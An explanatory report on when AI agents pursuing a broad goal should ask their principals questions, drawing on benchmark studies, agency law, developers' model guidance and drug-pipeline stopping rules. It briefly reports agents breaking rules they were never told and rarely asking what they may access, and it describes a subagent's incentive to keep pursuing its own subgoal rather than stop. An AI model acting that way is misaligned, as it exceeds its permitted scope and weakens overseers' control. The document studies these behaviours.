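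The value of asking also depends on when the agent asks. Once it has spent half the budget in the home country, it can use the answer only for the other half, so the answer is worth 12. If asking costs 15, it is worthwhile at the start but not halfway through.

The example also assumes that the foundation replies clearly and correctly. If one reply in ten is wrong and the agent follows it, the expected value after asking drops to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, so the answer is worth 16.

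Much of the burden of asking comes from the interruption itself, so an agent can reduce it by combining its questions. Three unrelated questions with a benefit of 10 each would together justify an interruption with a burden of 15, though none of them would alone.

### Serving both readings

The agent could also split the budget between the two countries. Whether this is better than spending it all in one depends on how quickly returns diminish. If every dollar does the same amount of good, half the budget in the right country brings half of the possible gain, for a result worth 60. But the agent would normally do the cheapest and most effective work first, so half the budget might bring a result worth 85.

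| What the agent does | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on the home country | 76 | 76 |
| Splits the budget equally | 60 | **85** |
| Value of asking first, compared with the better of these | 24 | 15 |

Diminishing returns make splitting the money between the problems better than betting it all on one, and they also make the principal's answer less valuable. If asking costs 20, an agent facing constant returns should ask, while one facing diminishing returns should split the money and proceed without asking.

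Unlike a split among the parts of a bundle, an even split between two readings of a goal sends half of the money to the wrong place. The agent accepts that loss to avoid the risk of spending all of the money on the wrong reading. It can't split the money this way when one reading forbids what the other requires.

### What to ask and what to look up

The agent can answer many of its questions without asking the foundation. For example, it can find out whether a district has vaccine doses in stock, which the foundation may not know. But if the foundation has never told anyone how much a death in forty years should count compared with one next year, the agent can't learn that through research.

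Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, studied this distinction in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. They classified 19,022 cases in which an agent lacked information at some step. The missing information was about the world in 89.1% of cases and about what the user wanted in 10.9%. In one example, a customer wants a later flight. An agent that only asks questions finds out what "later" means but also asks the customer for a ticket number it could have looked up. If the agent only looks things up, it finds the reservation and the available flights but books the wrong one because it never asks what "later" means.

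The foundation's agent would probably have to ask about a larger share of its unknowns than an agent in τ-bench would. Each τ-bench customer has a definite goal, but the foundation may not have decided what it wants on some points.

To estimate the two kinds of uncertainty, Li and colleagues have a language model propose several interpretations of the user's goal. For each interpretation, the model estimates the probabilities of the possible next actions. They measure the spread of these probabilities by their entropy, which is 0 bits when one action is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Then

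- uncertainty about the world = the average entropy within each interpretation
- uncertainty about the user = the entropy of the averaged probabilities − the average entropy within each interpretation

The table applies the formulas to two interpretations of the cancer mandate and two possible next actions.

| Next action if the foundation wants fewer deaths soon | Next action if it wants fewer deaths over fifty years | Uncertainty about the user | Uncertainty about the world | What the agent should do |
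|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund treatment | Fund tobacco control | 1 bit | 0 bits | Ask |
| Either, with equal probability | Either, with equal probability | 0 bits | 1 bit | Investigate |
| Fund treatment | Fund treatment | 0 bits | 0 bits | Act |

In the last row the agent still doesn't know what the foundation meant, but it has no reason to ask because both interpretations lead to the same action.

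Li and colleagues' system asks the user if its uncertainty about the user exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it investigates if its uncertainty about the world exceeds a second threshold, and acts if not. It asks first because the goal may determine which facts are worth looking up. That order suits a customer who replies at once. If the foundation takes a week to reply, the agent should first do any quick research that might make the question unnecessary, such as checking whether the foundation's charter names a country.

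The method works less well for long mandates because it compares only next actions. Under almost any reading of the cancer mandate, a sensible agent would begin by gathering data, so the method would detect no disagreement to ask about. The agent would have to compare whole draft plans instead. The interpretations also come from a single model, and if they share a mistake, their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

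Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, proposes a method that needs only a prompt. At each step, the model writes down its confidence in the action it has chosen and, separately, its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. If this uncertainty reaches a threshold, the agent asks the user for clarification. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts or because the user gave no size, and a single confidence score would not distinguish between the two. The method works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are unavailable, but it relies on the model's assessment of itself, and Matsnev lists overconfidence among the main limitations of such methods.

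### Choosing questions by information gain

Once an agent has decided to ask, it needs to choose a question. Several methods from 2026 choose the question by information gain, which is how much a question reduces uncertainty.

The system in *CLAIM* (2026) measures how much a model's answers vary by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy across the groups. It then repeats the calculation with a clarifying question and its answer added. The drop in entropy is the question's information gain, and the system selects the question with the largest gain to build its training data.

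Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, start from the gain that an agent can expect before it hears the reply:

Expected gain of a question = average over possible replies of (uncertainty about the goal now − uncertainty about the goal after the reply)

Computing this exactly would require considering every goal the user might have and every reply they might give. Deng and colleagues avoid this by training a model on tasks where the true goal is known. After each exchange, they reward the model for any increase in the log-probability it assigns to that goal. A model that asks nothing gets a reward of zero. The simulated user in training reveals details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could earn rewards with generic ones.

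This reward differs from *CLAIM*'s measure when an exchange makes the agent confident of the wrong goal. *CLAIM* would count a gain because the entropy falls, while Deng and colleagues' reward would be negative. Their approach also seems better than rewarding questions that merely look good. When they based the reward on another model's rating of question quality, agents completed fewer tasks than they did without asking questions.

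Information gain differs from the value of information because it ignores the stakes. If the agent considers four report formats equally likely, asking about the format would gain 2 bits. Asking about the country, where the two options have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, would gain only 0.88 bits, even though that answer is worth 24 points and the format may be worth nothing. The difference matters less for narrow tasks like booking a flight, where most missing details can spoil the result.

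These methods can fail more seriously when the goal is a bundle. If an agent treats five cancers as five equally likely readings of the mandate, asking "Which cancer do you mean?" appears to yield 2.3 bits of information, more than either of the other questions. If the principal then names one cancer, the agent will record a large gain and drop most of its mandate. The agent therefore has to check whether the goal is a bundle before it ranks questions.

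### What to ask about a bundled goal

A bundled goal raises questions about how its parts compare, what it excludes and how to judge the whole. The foundation's agent might ask the following.

| What is unclear | What the agent could ask | What the answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities among the parts | Should we avert as many deaths as possible in total, even if pancreatic cancer gets nothing? | Whether cancers without a good remedy get a share |
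| Exclusions | May we campaign for higher tobacco taxes? | Which methods of tobacco control are available |
| Time horizon | Does a death prevented in 2060 count as much as one prevented next year? | The balance between tobacco control and treatment |
| Measure of success | Should we count deaths, or years of life lost? | Whether cancers that kill younger people get more |

Pu and colleagues sort missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. The question about tobacco taxes concerns a constraint, and the others concern the goal. The agent can often find the inputs, such as where the mortality data are, and much of the context without help. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that constraints are the easiest to overlook.

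The foundation may have no answer ready. A board that has never discussed deaths in 2060 will probably find an abstract question about them hard. The agent could instead show the board two draft budgets, one for each answer, with the deaths each would probably prevent and when.

### Alternatives to asking

An agent can state an assumption and go ahead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, recommends this as one response to an unclear request. In the two-country example, the agent could write "I am assuming you mean the home country" and start work. If the foundation corrects a wrong assumption after a tenth of the budget is spent, the mistake loses 8 points instead of 80, and the expected value is 100 − 0.3 × 8 = 97.6. That is nearly as good as asking first, and the agent doesn't have to wait. But if nobody reads the message, the expected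 value is still 76.

Starting with reversible work also limits the damage. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover any it shouldn't have touched. The foundation's agent could compare screening methods or collect data on both countries while it waits for a reply, so that little time is lost. It should not hire nurses on the assumption that it can dismiss them later, because the foundation could not recover their wages and the clinics might not trust it again.

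The agent can also submit its plan for approval. OpenAI illustrates this with a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, hotel and transfers it intends to book, states that it is assuming non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks whether this is right. Unlike a question, a plan can reveal mistakes the agent didn't know it was making. An agent that wrongly assumes the home country is meant will never ask about it, but the foundation may notice the country's name in the plan.

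Approval is less useful, though, when the principal doesn't read the plan carefully. OpenAI warns that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions can train people to approve everything. Omissions are also harder to spot than errors, so the plan should list the cancers and methods it leaves out.

An agent can combine all of these. For the cancer mandate, it could send a one-page plan with the question about the country at the top and its smaller assumptions below, and collect data on both countries until the foundation replies.

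### What agency law lets an agent infer

The common law has rules for how people who act for others should interpret broad instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies these rules to AI. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, an agent's authority extends to "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A person who accepted the cancer mandate could presumably hire a laboratory to test samples without asking, even though the foundation never mentioned laboratories.

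The agent must also interpret its instructions reasonably to infer what the principal wants. This can narrow its authority as well as widen it, for instance by ruling out the plan to screen everybody for everything. The agent also may not exploit a gap in its instructions to benefit itself or someone else without the principal's consent.

An agent sometimes has a duty to seek clarification. Kolt notes that asking burdens the principal and can undermine the point of delegating, the same trade-off that the value of information quantifies. He also cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who observes that principals may leave instructions vague on purpose, because the agent is better placed to decide or because they can't foresee every situation. The foundation may have named no priorities because it wants the agent to work out where the money would do the most good. If the agent treated every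 gap as an oversight, it would keep handing back decisions the foundation had meant to delegate.

The law is stricter about delegating work. An agent can typically appoint a subagent only if the principal's words or actions give it reason to believe the principal consents, or if it can't reach the principal in an emergency. By that standard, the foundation's agent should get consent before it assigns breast cancer to one AI agent and tobacco control to another.

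These rules were developed for people, and it is debatable how far they should govern software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents. They instead use it to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and look for ways to satisfy that specification through software design and training. Kolt sees promise in training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, because they would then be more likely to ask.

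### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. With the cancer mandate, an agent might interpret the request too liberally by deciding that the foundation really cares about health in general and spending the money on malaria.

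Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they consider it a fault to ask more than necessary on simple agentic tasks. They set no threshold for when to ask because they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. In one example, a business has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The business may have meant to require English, or it may have wanted only formality and not considered French speakers. If the context doesn't settle which, Claude might reply formally in both languages. Covering both readings makes sense here because the second reply takes almost no extra effort.

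OpenAI relies more on explicit agreement. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* requires the assistant and the user to share a clear understanding of which subgoals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The assistant must stay within this scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. If a broader scope would substantially improve the results, the assistant has to ask for one. Each scope has a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until it gets a new scope. Any subagents must work within the same scope.

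When a goal bundles different problems, agreeing on the permitted subgoals is almost the same as agreeing on how to divide the goal. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent would need the foundation to accept tobacco control as a subgoal before working on it, even if the agent was sure the foundation would approve. Askell and colleagues' guidance seems to let an agent that is confident of approval start without asking, at least on work that could not do serious or irreversible harm.

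OpenAI has since revised its document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update mainly concerned other subjects, such as how models should relate to teenagers. The 29 October 2026 update is more relevant, because Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes it as clarifying the guidance on human intent and oversight, among other things.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

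## How often AI agents ask, and what asking gains

Left to themselves, AI agents usually guess and carry on when they lack information, instead of asking for it. In most experiments on this, researchers take a task with complete instructions and remove something the agent needs or make it vague. Answering an agent's questions often improves its results a good deal, but the improvement depends on what was missing, when the answer arrives and what the agent does with it.

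### Which gaps make an agent ask

Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of gap in instructions in AM-Bench, their October 2026 benchmark. They took 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a shared folder, and wrote seven versions of each. One version has complete instructions, and the other six leave the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. Context includes the inputs, such as which of several data sources to use. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do or open.

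They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its instructions and runs its tools), with three tries at every version, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and followed every rule, including any that the altered instructions left out.

| What was unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered |
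|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 76.5% | |
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | **31.8%** | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | **4.9%** | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when the constraints were missing, probably because an agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck, while one that doesn't know a rule can break it and still finish the job. With the constraints missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded. That score is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rules and the test included tools that broke them. Still, in 95% of runs the agent didn't ask what it was allowed to open, though it could have.

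This is a bad sign for the cancer mandate, because nothing would stop an agent from campaigning for higher tobacco taxes without asking permission.

Agents also seem to notice missing information more easily than vague wording. They asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues saw a related effect in office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three tries on 29.6% of tasks when they deleted a detail, but on 19.2% when they replaced it with vague words such as "the file". The researchers suggest that vague words lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion may show them that something is missing. A broad goal such as "Reduce deaths from cancer as much as you can" has no obvious gap to prompt a question.

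The harness, which is the software around the model, affects how often an agent asks at least as much as the model does. When instructions were incomplete, DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in a harness called NullClaw but in only 3.0% in another called OpenClaw. A model's asking rate therefore means little unless the harness is named too.

### Research agents that answer a different question

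Deep-research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what people leave out of their requests to these agents. Three junior researchers used one for two weeks and rewrote their query whenever a report disappointed them. In 176 cases, the final query included information missing from the original. The added information was usually the scope (the period, place or population), a technical term, or a preference about the answer.

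The team then removed the same kinds of information from the queries in three benchmarks and gave the edited queries to three agents, without warning them that a query might be incomplete. The table covers the queries missing all of these details. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
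|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6–18% | 80–93% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |

When only the scope was missing, no agent asked in more than 1.7% of runs on any benchmark. A query without its scope is still a valid question, but a broader one. In one example, a user wants to know about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that slows bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the query didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score for meeting the user's needs fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

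The principal may not notice such a mistake. On one benchmark, removing all the details cut the agents' scores by 60% to 65%. But for the two agents whose citations the team could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before. A foundation could therefore check the footnotes of a cancer report, find that they support its claims, and still not notice that the report is about the wrong patients.

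Runs in which the agent stated an assumption usually lost more quality than runs in which it noticed no gap, but this probably isn't evidence against stating assumptions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may miss a gap mainly when it is small and easy to fill, and notice it when any guess is likely to be wrong. The score also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can correct it.

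*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) reports a more artificial test. It uses planning puzzles in which a robot has to stack blocks or deliver packages but knows only some of its user's goals. A language model sees the plan the user expected the robot to follow and has to work out all of the user's goals. None of the four models tested asked a question. All four were fairly small models with downloadable weights, and the prompt told them to name the goals straight away, so this result is not very surprising.

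### How much the answers help

Nobody replied to the agents in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task.

When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. Of those runs, 95.2% failed, and with complete instructions the same systems would have succeeded in about 80.3% of the failed cases. Answers would therefore have raised the success rate by about 24 percentage points (0.318 × 0.952 × 0.803 ≈ 0.243). When constraints were missing, the gain would have been about 3 points (0.049 × 1.0 × 0.648 ≈ 0.032), because agents asked in only 4.9% of runs. In both cases, an answer would have rescued most of the runs in which agents asked.

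These estimates are optimistic because they hold only if the reply contains everything that was missing and the agent then works as if it had known it from the start.

Pu and colleagues directly measured the effect of asking by giving agents a tool for sending questions to a simulated user. Their benchmark, LHAW (February 2026), contains 285 versions of tasks from three older benchmarks, each with one or two important details deleted. Agents tried each version several times, and the team sorted the versions by outcome.

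| Class | Result of the trial runs | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 121 |
| Divergent | Some runs succeeded, and runs ended in different ways | 94 |
| Benign | The agent reliably worked out what was missing | 70 |

Sorting by results avoids judging from the wording alone whether a detail matters. For example, if the task is to summarize a file and the folder contains only one, deleting the file's name from the instructions should do no harm.

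The largest gains came on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that need several software tools. The table shows how often each model succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Model | Complete instructions | One item missing | One missing, able to ask | Two items missing | Two missing, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | **80.6%** |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
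| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | **76.3%** | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

The three scores of 100% occur because the team kept only tasks that those three models could do. Asking raised Opus 4.5's score by 13.2 points when one item was missing and by 41.9 points when two were. Its score after asking was higher with two items missing than with one, which is possible because the two groups contain different tasks (38 with one item missing and 62 with two). Newer models have since replaced all five models.

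Asking helped much less on the other two benchmarks. In TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm, average success fell from 66% to 30% when information was missing, and asking raised it only to 37%. Inadequate questions may be part of the reason. A model used to review the transcripts classified the agent as having asked too little in about a quarter of all runs with questions, but in nearly half of those that failed.

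Answers also help only where the missing detail matters. On the outcome-critical tasks in MCP-Atlas, being able to ask raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%. On the benign tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, but with only 20 tasks, that is a difference of two tasks.

### Asking fewer and better questions

Two models can gain the same amount from very different numbers of questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from being able to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs. Pu and colleagues divided each model's gain by the number of questions it asked and got 0.17 points per question for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.2. A principal would have answered more than twice as many questions from GPT-5.2 for the same improvement.

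Telling the agent how busy the principal is can reduce that work. The team added a note to Sonnet's instructions that described the user as either a supervisor waiting to answer questions or a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the supervisor note, the agent asked 266 questions, and its average progress through its tasks rose by 25.6 points. With the executive note, it asked 124 questions and progress rose by 16.7 points, which is about two thirds of the gain for less than half the questions. The foundation could add a similar sentence to its mandate.

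Making an agent write a plan first had a less clear effect. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 80% of runs when it had to plan explicitly and in 73% when it did not, and it asked more questions per run with planning. This fits the idea that drafting a plan reveals gaps. But on the outcome-critical tasks, where questions mattered most, its success rate was nearly the same with planning (18.4%) as without (17.5%).

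Another approach is to have a separate component look for gaps in the task description. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested this with coding agents. The system with the separate component resolved 69.4% of tasks with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that had to notice gaps while it worked and 54.8% for an agent that could not ask. The system with the separate component asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. On the rest, it resolved 76.9% and the agent that could not ask resolved 77.6%, so it seems to have not asked mostly when it already had the information it needed.

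When Sikes and Sreedharan told their models to ask questions, with another language model playing the user, asking helped or hurt depending on the model and the puzzle. Google's Gemma named exactly the right goals in 42% of the block-stacking puzzles, up from 13%. Alibaba's Qwen fell from 52% to 37% on puzzles about a rover that takes pictures. The share of Qwen's answers that included goals the user didn't have rose from 11% to 36%.

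The simulated user was part of the problem, because it sometimes mixed false statements into otherwise correct replies. A human principal can do that too. In the example of the foundation that works in two countries, one wrong reply in ten cut the value of asking by a third.

### How soon the answer has to arrive

In the same example, the value of an answer fell as more money was spent. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly real agents lose the benefit of an answer. On 84 of the LHAW tasks, they did not let the agents ask, but sent a message with the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model normally needed. One message began "By the way, please give me the result in" and named the file format.

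Their reasoning starts from how much of the work depends on the missing detail:

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail)

A goal affects almost everything an agent does, so the researchers expected answers about goals to lose value quickly. An input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by looking around, so answers about inputs should keep their value longer. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three tries on two of the benchmarks when a goal or an input was missing. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are repairs to real software.

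| When the detail arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the run | **78%** | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

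On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal gave nearly all of its possible benefit if it came at the start of the run, but very little if it came by the middle. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so an answer after 10% of the run came after the first or second action.

Late answers are worth less than early ones, but the evidence that they do harm is weak. The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer after 90% of the run still beat none by 25 points for goals and 12 for inputs. The clearest case of a late answer doing worse than none is for inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 25% with a late answer and 33% without one, a difference of about two successes among 28 combinations of task and model.

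Late answers probably remained more useful in software repair because an agent can rewrite its code. The pattern is also partly an artefact, since some repairs normally took a single action and all five messages in those repairs arrived at the same point.

For a long mandate, the share of the work that depends on the missing detail is a better guide to when to ask than the time elapsed. If the foundation's agent spends its first three months gathering data on every cancer, hardly any of that work depends on how much a death in 2060 should count, so an answer in the fourth month is almost as useful as one on the first day. But if the agent signs a five-year contract with a screening company in the second week, an answer after that comes too late to inform the contract.

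Models did not choose good moments to ask on their own. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask and were told in their instructions that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet completed more of its sessions than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to better questions.

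### Questions in everyday use

Agents behave rather differently when people use them at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, its questions increased faster than users' interruptions, and it stopped to ask more often than users stopped it.

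So an agent that hardly ever asks in one setting can ask a lot in another. There are several likely reasons:

- **What counts as asking.** The benchmarks mostly count questions about information that the researchers removed. When Anthropic sorted the reasons why Claude Code stopped, only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 35% it offered a choice between possible approaches, and in others it wanted test results, passwords or approval.
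- **Who is there to answer.** Someone using Claude Code interactively is often at the keyboard, so a question may cost them only seconds. In AM-Bench no reply ever came.
- **The product.** Claude Code has a mode in which it plans before it acts, and Anthropic notes that such features may affect how often it asks. The differences between harnesses in AM-Bench make this quite plausible.
- **The tasks.** People bring their own work to Claude Code, most of it software, and they can change the request as they go.

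The usage data also can't show whether the questions were good. Researchers who delete a detail from a task know what the agent should have asked, but Anthropic doesn't know this for its users' tasks. It warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself classified the sessions, because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading them.

When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. This suggests that Claude still missed some gaps it should have asked about. In a separate article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes getting agents to pursue the goals their users would want as one of the field's harder unsolved problems.

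### Missing details and bundled goals

The simulated users in these tests are easier to deal with than most principals. The one in LHAW has the original instructions, answers questions about the deleted details, and tells the agent to use its own judgement about everything else. The foundation might take a week to reply, or its board might disagree about the answer. Its agent would therefore probably gain less than the agents in LHAW did from asking the same number of questions.

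A larger limitation is that an agent passes these tests if it recovers or guesses the missing detail, but a bundled goal may have no such detail.

LHAW excludes some of the instructions that come closest to a bundle. Deleting a detail sometimes turns a task into a different one that makes sense by itself, as when "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users". Pu and colleagues filtered out these cases, which is sensible if the aim is to test whether agents notice missing information. But deleting "breast" from "reduce deaths from breast cancer" also leaves a goal that makes sense by itself, and that goal bundles different problems.

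The results for research queries without a scope are probably the nearest available evidence. Those queries were broad and looked complete, and the agents almost never asked about them. But they had a narrower question behind them, so asking for the scope would have been right. The foundation's agent would instead have to recognise that the breadth is intended and ask about priorities and limits. None of these experiments measures whether agents do this. Other researchers have given agents open-ended mandates and watched what they did, but that work is more about how agents behave over time than what they ask at the start.

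## Dividing effort among the parts, as drug developers do

Once the foundation has confirmed that it wants every part of its mandate pursued, the agent has to decide how much money and time to give each part, and when to give up on one. Drug companies face similar decisions. "Treat cancer", like "reduce deaths from cancer", is too broad to be a single project, and most of the projects a company starts will fail, though nobody can predict which. The agent can borrow only some of the companies' methods, because a company needs a profit and the foundation wants fewer deaths.

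### From a disease area to projects

A company usually begins by writing a target product profile for each drug it might develop. This short document describes the finished drug, including who would take it, how much it must help them and which side effects would be tolerable. It often gives both the minimum result worth having and the result the company hopes for. A profile for an ovarian cancer drug might look like this (the details are invented).

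| | Minimum | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Women whose cancer has returned after chemotherapy | All women with advanced disease |
| Benefit | 3 more months before the tumour grows again | 12 more months, and longer survival |
| Safety | Side effects no worse than those of chemotherapy | Milder side effects |
| Use | Infusion in hospital every three weeks | Daily tablet at home |

The minimum is useful because the company sets it before there are any results to defend. A team that has spent five years on a drug that delays tumour growth by three weeks will be tempted to call that a success.

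The foundation's agent could write a similar profile for each subgoal. For self-sampling kits, the minimum might be that 40% of women return the kit and 80% of those who test positive get treatment. The treatment figure would show whether a programme was testing women without treating those who need it.

The company then tests the drug in stages. After laboratory and animal studies, it looks for a safe dose in a small group of people in phase 1 trials. In phase 2 it looks for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3 it usually compares the drug with the existing treatment in a large group. At a stage gate after each stage, the company compares the results with the profile and decides whether to pay for the next stage.

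The savings can be large. Chaudhuri and colleagues simulated a portfolio of ovarian cancer drugs using the costs and chances of success in the table. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Stage | Cost | Chance of passing | Projects that reach it | Average spending per project started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | $23 million | 66.9% | 100% | $23 million |
| Phase 2 | $61 million | 45.8% | 66.9% | $41 million |
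| Phase 3 | $212 million | 43.3% | 30.6% | $65 million |
| Regulator's decision | not counted | 95.2% | 13.3% | |

Only 12.6% of projects end in an approved drug. Running all three phases costs $296 million per project, but a company that drops projects once they fail a phase spends an average of $129 million. This lowers its cost per approved drug from about $2.3 billion to $1.0 billion, even though the drugs themselves are no better.

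Drug companies have little freedom to change the order of the phases, but an agent can often choose which check to do first. If the checks are independent, it should divide the effort each one takes by its chance of ending the project, and start with the lowest ratio. Suppose asking the health ministry whether it would allow self-sampling takes two days and has a 20% chance of ending the project, while a survey of women in the district takes ten days and has a 50% chance of ending it. The ratios are 10 and 20, so the agent should ask the ministry first. That order takes 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 days on average, and the reverse order takes 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11.

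### When to stop

A stopping rule states in advance which results will end a project. The agent should base it on the effort still needed and the possible gain, not on the effort already spent.

For example, suppose an ovarian cancer drug has passed phase 2, and then new evidence lowers its chances. Chaudhuri and colleagues value an approved drug at $2.1 billion. If we ignore the years of delay, phase 3 is worth its $212 million cost as long as the chance of approval is above 212 ÷ 2,100, or about 10%. The $84 million already spent on the first two phases doesn't affect that threshold.

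A company with a limited budget should be stricter, because it could spend the $212 million on new projects instead. New projects produce one approved drug for about every $1.02 billion, so $212 million would produce 0.21 approvals on average. The company should stop work on the old drug unless its chance of approval is above about 21%, twice the earlier threshold.

The right moment to abandon one subgoal therefore depends on how promising the others are. A subagent that works only on breast cancer can't judge this, because it doesn't know what its budget could achieve elsewhere.

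A subagent may also have a reason not to stop. Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012), in *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques*, describe this problem in small drug companies. When a company has only one or two drugs, its employees' and managers' livelihoods depend on them, so development tends to continue until the money runs out. A subagent has a similar incentive if its reward depends on its own subgoal. Whoever oversees the whole mandate should therefore decide when to stop.

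### AstraZeneca's 5R framework

AstraZeneca, a large British-Swedish drug company, rewrote its criteria for continuing projects after a poor decade. According to *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014), a review of the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 identified five factors that mattered most to a project's success. AstraZeneca calls them the five Rs:

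- **Right target:** does the molecule that the drug acts on really drive the disease?
- **Right tissue:** does enough of the drug reach the part of the body where it has to work?
- **Right safety:** is the gap between a helpful dose and a harmful one wide enough?
- **Right patient:** which patients are likely to respond?
- **Right commercial potential:** would the drug be better than its competitors, and would anyone pay for it?

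The company also wanted its teams to practise "truth seeking", with more rigorous and quantitative decisions about which projects to continue.

The share of the company's drug candidates that made it to the end of phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. But these numbers come from an in-house report on a single research unit, as The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) points out. Comparing one company before and after a change also can't show how much of the improvement the change caused.

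One reason is that AstraZeneca also changed how many projects it ran. Cytel, a company that sells software for designing clinical trials, reports that AstraZeneca began 287 discovery programmes in the earlier period and 76 in the later one. Cutting projects alone can raise a success rate. A company with 12 successes among 300 projects has a success rate of 4%. If it had never started 225 of the failures, its rate would be 16%. That would save a lot of money, but patients would get no additional drugs.

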